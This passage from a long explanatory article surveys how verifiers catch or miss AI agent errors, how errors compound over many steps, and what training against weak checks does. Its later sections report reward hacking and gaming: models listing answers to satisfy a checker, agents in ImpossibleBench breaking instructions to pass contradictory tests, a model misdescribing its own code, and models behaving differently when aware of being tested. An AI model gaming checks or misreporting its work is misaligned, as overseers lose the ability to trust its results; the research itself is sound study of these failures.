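where r is the share of detected errors that the agent repairs, and b is the share of false alarms that lead it to break correct work. The verifier checked 397 workbooks, 40 of which were wrong. It accepted all 357 correct ones and 32 of the wrong ones, so t was 100% and f was 80%. The agent repaired six of the eight errors that the verifier caught, and these six tasks are the whole gain.

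The step added little mainly because the verifier missed four in five errors. If it had caught all 40 and the agent had still repaired three quarters of them, the gain would have been 7.5 points. Better repairs alone would have added at most half a point. The choice of verifier also seemed to matter. When Claude compared the values itself, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two, though this was a single run.

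How the gain divides between scaffold and verification also depends on what counts as verification. The version that scored 89.75% already included instructions for the model to validate its own work, so the 1.5 points measure only what a second, separate check added. On GAIA, the set of general-assistant tasks, Dastidar attributes about 10 points to splitting the work between a planner and other models, 4 to choosing a suitable model for each step, and 1 to the planner's checks on the results, though these are rough internal estimates.

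*Harness-Bench* suggests that better checks could catch many more errors. Yao, Tan and colleagues sorted the errors in 6,864 sampled runs into six categories, and verification errors were the most common. In one task, an applicant had sent a revised CV and a separate declaration that was still valid. The agent downloaded only the CV, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the applicant an unnecessary reminder. It later verified the files it had downloaded, but that check couldn't reveal a file it hadn't downloaded.

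### When withholding is worth it

A verification step can also hold back doubtful work without repairing it. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (November 2026) tested six kinds of added check on records that a model had extracted. Voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and didn't make the records more accurate. Replacing generated values with lookups in a reliable source helped more. InfoQ recommends tracking the yield, the share of records that the system releases, because a system can look more accurate just by releasing fewer records.

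Suppose a company extracts 1,000 invoice records, 900 of them correct, and uses the example verifier with a true-pass rate of 95% and a false-pass rate of 20%:

| | Correct records released | Wrong records released | Records withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Verifier withholds doubtful records | 855 | 20 | 125 |
| A person also corrects the withheld records | 980 | 20 | 0 |

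In the second row, withholding records raises the accuracy of those released from 90% to almost 98%. It removes 80 wrong records but also 45 correct ones. If nobody reviews the withheld records, this is worthwhile only if a wrong record does more than about 0.56 times (45/80) as much harm as a correct one does good. Paying a wrong invoice probably does that much harm, but a wrong tag in a photo collection may not.

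The third row shows the stronger reason for withholding records, which is that a person can fix 80 of the 100 errors by reading the 125 withheld records instead of all 1,000. This works only if someone has time to read them, and the 20 wrong records that passed will still go unnoticed.

Database queries are a good candidate for extra checks, because a wrong query can run without an error and return a believable number. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to check queries that a model wrote from plain-language questions. One translates the query back into plain language and compares it with the question. The other runs the query on small made-up datasets, much like a software test. These methods flagged 64% of a leading system's errors, so the system could decline to answer and let the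 user rephrase the question. The paper also shows that over two thirds of the apparent errors on three standard benchmarks came from faulty answer keys.

Letting an agent decline to answer may also keep it from running until it hits a step or token limit. In a small pilot, Afoud and Wu gave an 8-billion-parameter model questions that each required four successive lookups. Without outside checks, all ten runs hit a step or token limit before the agent produced an answer. With checks and the option to decline, it answered in eight of ten runs and declined in the other two. Simple program rules, such as checking whether the answer appears in the retrieved text, led to eight of the nine corrections and cost nothing to run. But the pilot used only five questions, and the version with checks also had new rules about repeated actions and unreadable output, which may account for some of the improvement.

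## How uncaught errors build up over many steps

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will usually fail a 100-step task if a single error ruins the result. Real agents can do better than this because they repair some errors, or worse because one error can lead to others. Checking each step can make much longer tasks possible, but only some tasks divide into steps whose answers can be checked separately.

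### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task has n steps and fails if any of them is wrong. The agent gets each step right with probability q, whatever happened before, and never repairs an error. Its chance of success is then

q^n

With q = 0.99, this is about 37% for 100 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that it falls below 50% at 69 steps.

Now add a check after each step that catches and repairs a share r of the errors. A step stays wrong only if the agent makes an error and the check doesn't fix it, so the chance of success becomes

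(1 − (1 − q) × (1 − r))^n

These figures are illustrations for q = 0.99, not measurements:

| Check after each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Longest task with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 68 steps |
| Repairs 30% of errors | 93% | 50% | 0.1% | 98 steps |
| Repairs 90% of errors | 99% | 90% | 37% | 692 steps |

A check that corrects a fraction r of an agent's errors multiplies the length of task the agent can manage by about 1/(1 − r). That factor is 10 if the check corrects 90% of errors, but only 1.4 if it corrects 30%. The lower rate may be closer to current practice. In the study by Luo and colleagues, agents' first checks led to the repair of about 30% of wrong candidates, though these were complete candidates rather than single steps.

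The formula also leaves out cases where the check leads the agent to break a correct step. Suppose the better check does this to one correct step in 200. Success over 100 steps then drops from 90% to 55%. At one in 100, success drops to 33%, which is worse than having no check. Correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even rare false alarms can greatly reduce success.

The same arithmetic is a reason for optimism about better models. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% extends the longest task in the table from 68 steps to 692, though the gain looks tiny on a short test. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

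### How well the formula fits

In some tests, agents do far better than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked jobs on simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. The models passed 93% of the jobs when given each one separately. Multiplying their success rates predicts that they would pass 41.4% of the 20-job chains, but they passed 74.4%.

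Part of the gap comes from the grading, which covers only the last job and the earlier jobs it depends on. Some steps didn't matter, and the median successful run needed only 14 tool calls. Success was also correlated across jobs, since a model that could handle a service's early jobs could usually handle the later ones. The 74.4% excludes two services whose full chains no model passed. Including them lowers it to 60.9%.

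Other agents do worse than the formula predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks about four times as long, for which the formula predicts 33%. The paper concludes that reliability falls faster than independent errors would explain. That doesn't seem to hold for the average of its ten models, which fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, whereas the formula predicts about 34%.

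Even a good fit to a curve of the form q^n wouldn't show that the error rate stays constant. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that very different patterns of error within a task can produce the same curve of success against length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that q^n fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying near perfect up to a certain length.

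An agent can appear to become more reliable as a task goes on because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right in half of its tasks and 98% in the other half, and a single error fails a task. It completes 52% of 100-step tasks and 42% of 200-step tasks. If it gets through the first 100 steps, it therefore has an 81% chance of getting through the next 100. This is higher than 52% because the hard tasks have mostly failed by step 100, leaving mostly easy ones, while the error rate within each task stays the same.

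How an agent's failure rate changes during a task matters for interpreting METR's time horizon, the task length, measured in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Zhao quotes the researcher Toby Ord, who initially proposed that agents fail at a constant rate but concluded in 2026 that the rate falls as a task goes on. The curves Ord used can't establish that it falls, and they are also compatible with a rising rate.

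### Why later steps can be less reliable

To see whether errors make further errors more likely, researchers have to examine the individual steps of a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of common words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it answered without reasoning first.

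The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and controlled what share were wrong. They counted the next answer as correct if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Larger models did better than smaller ones when a long history was correct, but not when it was full of mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of errors.

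Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

Telling models to recheck the total on every turn had mixed results. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the longer replies used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the recheck. Deleting old turns from the context helped more, but that method suits this task because the model needs only the latest total.

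Zhao found another reason not to treat q as fixed, which is that it can fall as a task gets longer. Qwen3-8B carried out a chain of small multiplications and additions that was either 24 or 48 steps long, with the same first 24 steps in both versions. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In a later experiment, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of this kind of gap. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the gap between 48 and 96 steps was 31.5 percentage points, and the lists explained about half of it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which follows up the work of Sinha and colleagues, cites evidence that extra length lowers accuracy even when it consists of blank space. A team that measures q on short tasks will therefore tend to overestimate it for long ones.

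Newer models still decline on long tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code that simulates events in a 3D world. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage simulations as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in Codex, so the scaffold matters here too. Longer simulations may also be harder in other ways, so the build-up of errors may not explain the whole decline.

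For everyday agent work, the evidence is mostly observational. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures for an early coding agent based on GPT-4. Its attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failed edit may have confused the model, or the file may have been hard to edit.

### When a later step takes a result as given

An error can also spread without making the model less accurate. In the shop's case, one agent writes the function that returns zero for customers without orders. A second agent uses it to produce the yearly summary, and a third uses the summary to plan next year's discounts. The second and third agents may do their steps correctly. If they check their work, they compare it with the figures they received, and it matches. The evidence of the error is in the customer records, which the third agent never sees.

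A single agent can do the same thing to itself when it summarises early findings and discards the details. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, studied agents that diagnose IT failures. In their example, a database runs out of memory because a flash sale sends it too much traffic. The log shows a memory error, so the database looks like the cause. An agent that settles on the database too early will recommend restarting it, and the memory will fill up again.

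The order in which agents saw the evidence strongly affected their accuracy. When the researchers rearranged the investigation to go from symptoms to cause, without adding any information, the rate at which agents were right in most of their runs improved by 14% to 70%, depending on the model. Agents tended to keep their early wrong conclusions even when later evidence contradicted them.

Strong agents may repair an early error, so blaming a failure on the first mistake can be misleading. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the first mistake in a run from the decisive one, whose consequences best explain the failure. The decisive mistake is difficult to find even afterwards. GPT-5.1, the best model tested without special tools, was right in only 18% of cases. The paper's method, which first converts the record of the run into a graph of linked steps, located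 the faulty step in 22% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset and model.

### Incorrect verification in failed runs

Jha and colleagues also sorted the failures in their agents' runs using MAST, a list of 14 failure types that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. MAST has three groups:

- **System design issues** include repeating steps, ignoring the task's instructions and not recognising when the work is done.
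- **Inter-agent misalignment** includes withholding information from another agent, failing to ask for clarification and acting against one's own stated reasoning.
- **Task verification** covers stopping too early, checking too little or not at all, and incorrect verification, in which the agent approves wrong output.

Of all these types, incorrect verification differed most between failed and successful runs:

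| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Repeating a step, by contrast, was common whether or not the run succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash repeated a step in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones.

Incorrect verification and failure occur together in these figures, but this doesn't establish that one causes the other. They overlap partly by definition, because a failed run normally ends with a wrong answer, and if the agent declared that answer sound, the run contains incorrect verification. A confusing incident could also cause both, because it is hard to diagnose and a wrong diagnosis is hard to spot. In many runs, the agent never retrieved the evidence that would have revealed the incident's cause, so better checking of what it had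 found might not have prevented the failure.

A stronger test would give the same agents a better check on the same incidents and count how many more they solve. Jha and colleagues did something close to this with EoG, a system in which an ordinary program selects which part of the IT system to examine next. The model examines one part at a time and labels it healthy, a symptom or the origin of the problem. If a label changes, the program reopens the labels of neighbouring parts. GPT-5.1 reliably identified 88.6% of the true causes with this reopening and 82.9% without it. For the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B, reopening raised the figure from 40.0% to 65.7%. Revisiting earlier conclusions therefore prevents some failures, and it seems to help weaker models more.

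### Checking every small step

One way to keep errors from building up over a long task is to divide it into small steps and check each one before the next begins. Suppose the check is perfect and q is 0.99. If the check runs only at the end of a 1,000-step task and the agent starts again after every failure, the agent needs about 23,000 complete runs on average. If the check runs after every step and the agent repeats only the wrong steps, it needs about 1,010 steps in total.

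Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this idea to an extreme with a system called MAKER. It solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. For each move, MAKER does the following:

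1. A program gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The program discards replies that are too long or wrongly formatted, because these are more often wrong.
4. It collects further replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
5. It passes the winning move and position to a fresh call of the model, which sees none of the earlier moves.

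If the model is right with probability q and all its wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^k)

The model, GPT-4.1 mini, was wrong on roughly one move in a thousand. At that rate, the formula gives these chances of completing the whole puzzle without an error:

| Votes ahead (k) | Chance of zero errors in 1,048,575 moves |
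|---|---|
| 1 (a single reply) | Practically zero |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

MAKER accepted a move once it led every alternative by three votes, and it made every move correctly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need few extra votes per step.

This works even though MAKER has no outside verifier. It accepts a move because several replies agree, which is reliable only if the model's most common answer is correct. If that answer is wrong, requiring a larger lead makes the error more likely. For example, if a model chooses the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move 60% of the time, the right move wins in 23% of cases when a three-vote lead is required, and in only 2% when a ten-vote lead is required.

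*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found a few hard moves in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. Most moves were easy, but o4-mini got these few wrong more than half the time. Solving the puzzle one isolated move at a time failed with more than 11 pieces a side, even with voting. A puzzle with 12 a side needs only 168 moves, so a few hard steps can matter more than the total number of steps. The paper's method gives the model slightly more context. When the model's replies disagree, it predicts eight moves ahead from both the current and the previous position, and the method takes its votes from these overlapping predictions. Looking ahead can expose a wrong move if it leads to a contradiction. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 pieces a side.

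The Towers of Hanoi suits MAKER unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan, and each step needs only the position of the disks and the previous move. Each step has only one correct move, which makes votes easy to compare, and a discarded reply changes nothing in the outside world. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could also solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test execution over many steps.

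Some ordinary work is similar. An agent that copies 10,000 invoices into a database can handle each one separately, and a program can check that the items add up to the total. Investigating an IT failure is less suited to this division, because the importance of one finding may depend on a later one. EoG still divides the investigation into small judgments, but it has to be able to revisit them. Software also has to do the dividing. When Jha and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 to follow the same procedure by itself, it reliably found 2.9% of the causes instead of 88.6%.

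Dividing a task into steps doesn't help when the error lies in how the steps fit together. In the shop's code, returning zero is reasonable for a function that only has to keep the monthly report from crashing, and averaging the results is a reasonable way to write a yearly summary. Each step would pass its own check, and every vote might be unanimous. A check can find the error only if it covers both steps and tests the yearly figure against what it is supposed to mean.

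## Training models against a weak verifier

Developers also use verifiers to train models. The model attempts many tasks, a verifier checks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce work like the attempts that passed. A false pass therefore makes similar wrong work more likely. Random verifier errors usually just slow the model's learning, but if the verifier reliably accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model may learn to give that kind of answer instead of doing the task.

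### From a verdict to a lesson

The simplest method is filtering. Developers keep the attempts that the verifier accepts and train the model to imitate them.

Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected attempts. A common version, called GRPO, works like this:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
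3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive score become more likely and those with a negative score less likely.

Suppose one of eight attempts is correct, and the verifier accepts it along with one wrong attempt. Both score +1.73 and the other six score −0.58, so training reinforces the wrong attempt as strongly as the correct one. If the verifier instead accepts only the wrong attempt, that attempt scores +2.65 and the correct one scores −0.38, so training pushes the model away from the right answer. If all eight attempts get the same verdict, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

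### Filtering solutions to hard problems

False passes do the most damage to filtered data on problems that the model rarely solves. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, calculate what share of the passing attempts is wrong. For a solve rate p, a false-pass rate f and a verifier that accepts every correct attempt, the share is

(1 − p) × f / (p + (1 − p) × f)

The denominator is the total pass rate, so this is one minus the pass precision, which also sets the ceiling on retrying. With a false-pass rate of 2%, 10,000 attempts give these results:

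| Solve rate | Correct attempts that pass | Wrong attempts that pass | Wrong share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 15% |
| 2% | 200 | 196 | 49% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 199 | 80% |

Making more attempts per problem brings more of the hardest problems into the data. A problem with a 0.5% solve rate has about a 5% chance of producing a passing attempt in two tries, but a 33% chance in sixteen.

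To test this, Rao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B attempt mathematics problems up to eight times, with a verifier that compared the final answers with an answer key. Three people with mathematics PhDs then re-graded 100 passing solutions from each of three groups, without knowing which group a solution came from. They judged 28% of the solutions wrong when the model had needed one or two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. The difference between the first and last groups is too large to attribute to chance, although only one person graded each solution.

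Many of the rejected solutions presumably reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, since the verifier had already matched their final answers to the key. These figures therefore probably don't mean that half of the final answers were wrong. The acceptance criterion determines whether a right answer with faulty reasoning counts as a false pass.

More attempts didn't always make training worse. Raising the number of attempts per problem from two to sixteen gave Llama 3.1 8B three times as many training examples but lowered its score on five mathematics benchmarks from 21.7% to 20.7%. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 56.7% to 57.8%. In another test with Llama, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the answer key with zeros. The model found a solution matching the false answer in 28.1% of cases with sixteen attempts, compared with 4.3% with two. But its final accuracy was higher with sixteen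 attempts, at 19.1% compared with 12.7%, so a small, cleaner set of examples can be worse than a large one with more errors.

### Random errors mostly slow learning down

Reinforcement learning can tolerate a surprisingly bad verifier if its errors are random. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version of GRPO and shows that the direction of learning depends on the rate at which the verifier passes correct answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones. If the difference is positive, the model eventually learns to give correct answers. If it is zero, the model doesn't improve, and if it is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers. The size of the difference affects only how fast the model learns.

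The example verifier from earlier sections passes 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Because of this difference of 0.75, a model trained against it could in theory learn to solve every task it can already solve occasionally. Retrying with the same verifier is limited to 35% pass precision at a solve rate of 10%, because it acts on a single verdict. Training combines verdicts from many attempts, so the higher pass rate of correct answers leads the model to favor them over time.

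When the training budget is limited, noise in the verifier does reduce performance. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports experiments in which Qwen3 8B learned to write short Python programs while the researchers inverted the test results for some groups of attempts. Inverting 20% of the groups changed the final score by less than 1 point on average, though the data are compatible with a loss of 2.9 points. At 30% the loss was about 2 points, and from 40% performance dropped substantially. Errors in the test results for individual attempts did more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that a 10% rate of such errors lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

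Tolerance for reward errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 with rewards inverted for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were inverted for 30% of the questions, which the simple theory doesn't predict.

In all these experiments, the verifier's errors were randomly redrawn during training. A real test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out.

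### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied repeatable verifier errors by training small models to add and subtract decimals. With a correct verifier, accuracy reached about 86%. They then made the verifier also accept any answer that contained a certain word. Accuracy levelled off at 64% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

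The words had such different effects because the model included them in different ways. It could begin with "Certainly" and then work out the sum as usual. But to use "python", it wrote something like a program and made up the output. Training rewarded that whole way of answering, and the model lost its ability to do the sums.

The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict how much it harmed training. One verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and the model's accuracy levelled off. Another accepted errors in only one direction, so it passed fewer wrong answers, but training went worse. Even widespread rejection of correct answers did less harm. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

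Models can also find weaknesses in ordinary verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run against a model judge in which 94% of outputs became the same stock opening phrase. With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

### Training on ordinary weak tests

Weak software tests did much less harm in a small experiment. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and analyses in advance.

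In total, 2,821 programs earned rewards by passing the original tests but failed the larger set. An audit found that 47.57% of these were wrong, while the rest failed because of flaws in the larger set or could not be confirmed as wrong. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained with them did only 0.20 points worse on new tasks. The estimated likely maximum loss was 0.75 points. The share of false passes stayed flat during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Training seems to have preserved existing errors without teaching the model to look for gaps in the tests. Results might differ with larger models or longer training.

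The results may conflict partly because the same wrong answer is accepted on more problems in some studies than in others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each, and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, but the share after training averaged 16% when all 64 problems had the same one.

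The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so when the verifier rejects an answer on one problem, the model becomes less likely to give that answer on all of them, and more likely when the verifier accepts it. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

This could explain why the word "python", which worked on every sum, was so harmful while Zhang's weak tests were not. In the largest category of false passes he examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. But the evidence from the multiplication problems is uneven. With a shared wrong answer, the final proportion of wrong rewards ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. It rose in all ten when training took larger steps.

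### Faulty tasks counted as agent errors

Training can also go wrong because the task itself is broken. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Hu, Shukla and Huang, ICLR 2026 workshop) considers failures caused by ambiguous instructions, unreliable tests or broken environments. If developers count these failures as agent errors, they add noise to the training signal.

In GRPO, a task whose verifier rejects every attempt does little direct harm, since all the scores are zero. A task does more harm when a few attempts pass for the wrong reason, for example because the agent guessed a function name that the instructions never mentioned. Training then rewards the guess and penalises equally good attempts that used a different name.

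Hu and colleagues had people sort failures in a software benchmark into agent errors and task defects. The annotators' agreement was 0.929, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They then built AutoTriage, in which a model investigates each failure by running code and reading logs. The best version, using GPT-5.2 Codex, reached 0.833. Weaker models blamed the task too often and gave plausible defences of the agent. A developer who relied on them to clean training data would discard valid tasks, probably including many from which the agent could learn the most.

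### What corrections can do

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that developers generally can't tell from the training record alone which passes are false. The record shows the same reward for a wrong answer that passes as for a correct one. More training data of the same kind doesn't help, so developers need independent evidence about correctness. In the paper's experiments, auditing part of the responses and correcting the training signal reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

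Developers need that evidence more often when accuracy collapses than when it levels off. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a correct one on some training steps. Where accuracy had levelled off, using the correct verifier on one step in ten prevented most of the loss. Preventing a collapse required it on every second step, and the model usually kept using the trigger word alongside correct work.

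Other methods use the verifier's known error rates to correct the rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats, and the correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real verifiers, the same approach raised accuracy by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. It failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, and nobody has tested it on false passes that a model can learn to trigger.

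Repairing the verifier is more direct. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task before training and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. These counts predicted fairly well where false passes would occur during training (correlation 0.80). Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false passes. The multiplication experiment suggests first making the verifier reject wrong answers that pass on many tasks. Repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart.

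A judge trained to reject known tricks can still accept wrong answers. This training cut one judge's average number of false passes from 655 to 42 per run and prevented all eight collapses, but a new search found inputs that made judges trained this way accept between 9% and 31% of wrong answers.

### Measuring reward hacking

Reward hacking means satisfying the check without doing the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find general rules, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models instead listed the answer for each train, which satisfied a checker that looked only at the answers. GPT-5 and Olmo3, which had been trained with automatic verifiers, did this, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which hadn't, did not.

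Those models differ in many other ways, but a training experiment supports the link. Gupta and Joshi report that during training against a weak checker, a model's reward kept rising after about step 250 while its true performance stalled. With a stricter checker, reward and true performance stayed close together.

Coding agents can also hack tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. They told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if the two conflicted. An agent could pass only by violating these instructions.

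GPT-5 cheated to pass 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong expected result, it did so only 2.9% of the time. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

Changing the instructions or giving agents an alternative to cheating made a large difference. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% when it was instructed to stop and explain the conflict. On SWE-bench, letting agents hand the task to a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks.

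These are 2025 models, and newer ones still cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported average cheating rates of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30% for Claude Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark. The tasks differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so the figures don't show whether cheating has become more or less common.

A November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned reward hacking on its training tasks could become misaligned more broadly and act against its developers' intentions elsewhere. Zhang points out that the wrong programs in his experiment looked like honest attempts, so they may not carry the same risk.

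Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Honest error or an attempt to satisfy the grader

A false pass doesn't show the model's intent. In the shop's case, the agent misunderstood the yearly summary and wrote a test with the same mistake. Another agent might know that its code is wrong and submit it because it passes. "Intent" here means only that the model's behaviour depends on the check as well as the task. Researchers can test for this by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

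The two versions of ImpossibleBench help separate these cases. In one version, a test has a wrong expected result, and an agent may sincerely treat that test as the real requirement. In the other, two tests contradict each other, and no ordinary program can pass both, so misreading the task can't explain a pass. The drop from 92% to 1% shows that GPT-5 could recognise the conflict when the prompt told it to look for one.

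Zhang's results suggest the model's errors were honest, because it made the same mistakes before it had received any reward from the weak tests. METR's August 2026 investigation of an OpenAI evaluation suggests the opposite, since the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

An agent's own account of its work is weaker evidence. In some of Fable 5.2's runs, the model's explanations sounded honest, so peralice at first suspected a fault in the grader. But the numbers the model gave when describing its solutions differed from those in the code, and the difference mattered.

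Telling a model that it is being tested can also help show whether its cheating is an honest mistake. In one environment, a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Such a sentence shouldn't make honest mistakes much rarer, so the drop suggests that Fable 5.2 could often avoid the shortcut. But peralice calls the work very tentative and, because such tests are expensive, tried only the most informative of the prompt changes from an earlier post.

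Readings of a model's internal activity could provide evidence that its words don't. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions. In 43% of audit transcripts, such readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The card gives little information about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. If awareness improved its behavior, audits would underestimate how often the model hacks rewards in ordinary use.

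## Proof checkers and the errors they cannot catch

Proof checkers are the strictest verifiers an AI agent can use. They accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules of a logic, so an agent can retry any number of times with almost no risk that a wrong proof will be accepted. In 2026, AI systems settled famous open problems with proofs that a proof checker accepted. But if the formal statement leaves out part of what someone wanted, the checker can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

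### From a statement to a checked proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people and agents write proofs that a computer can check. Rocq, formerly called Coq, is another. Suppose an agent has to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. Someone writes the claim in Lean's formal language: for all whole numbers a and b, if a is even and b is even, then a + b is even. "Even" needs a definition too, such as "equal to 2 × k for some whole number k". Many definitions come from Mathlib, a large shared library.
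2. The agent writes a proof. It sets a = 2 × k and b = 2 × m and shows that a + b = 2 × (k + m). It can spell out the steps or call tactics, which are small programs that look for the steps.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary inferences.
4. A small program called the kernel checks each inference. Here it confirms that the definition of "even" supplies k and m, and that a rule already proved in the library turns 2 × k + 2 × m into 2 × (k + m).
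5. If any inference doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof, and the agent can try again.

It makes no difference how the agent found the proof, because the kernel checks only the result.

When a checker never accepts a wrong proof, false passes don't limit the accuracy an agent can reach by retrying. This matters most for hard problems. If an agent proves a theorem once in 10,000 attempts, the verifier must accept fewer than about 1 in 190,000 wrong proofs for 95% of the accepted proofs to be correct. The coding benchmarks discussed earlier accepted about a quarter of incorrect work.

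### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is software and can have bugs. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of "False", a statement that is never true. Anything follows from a false statement, so such a bug makes every statement provable. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

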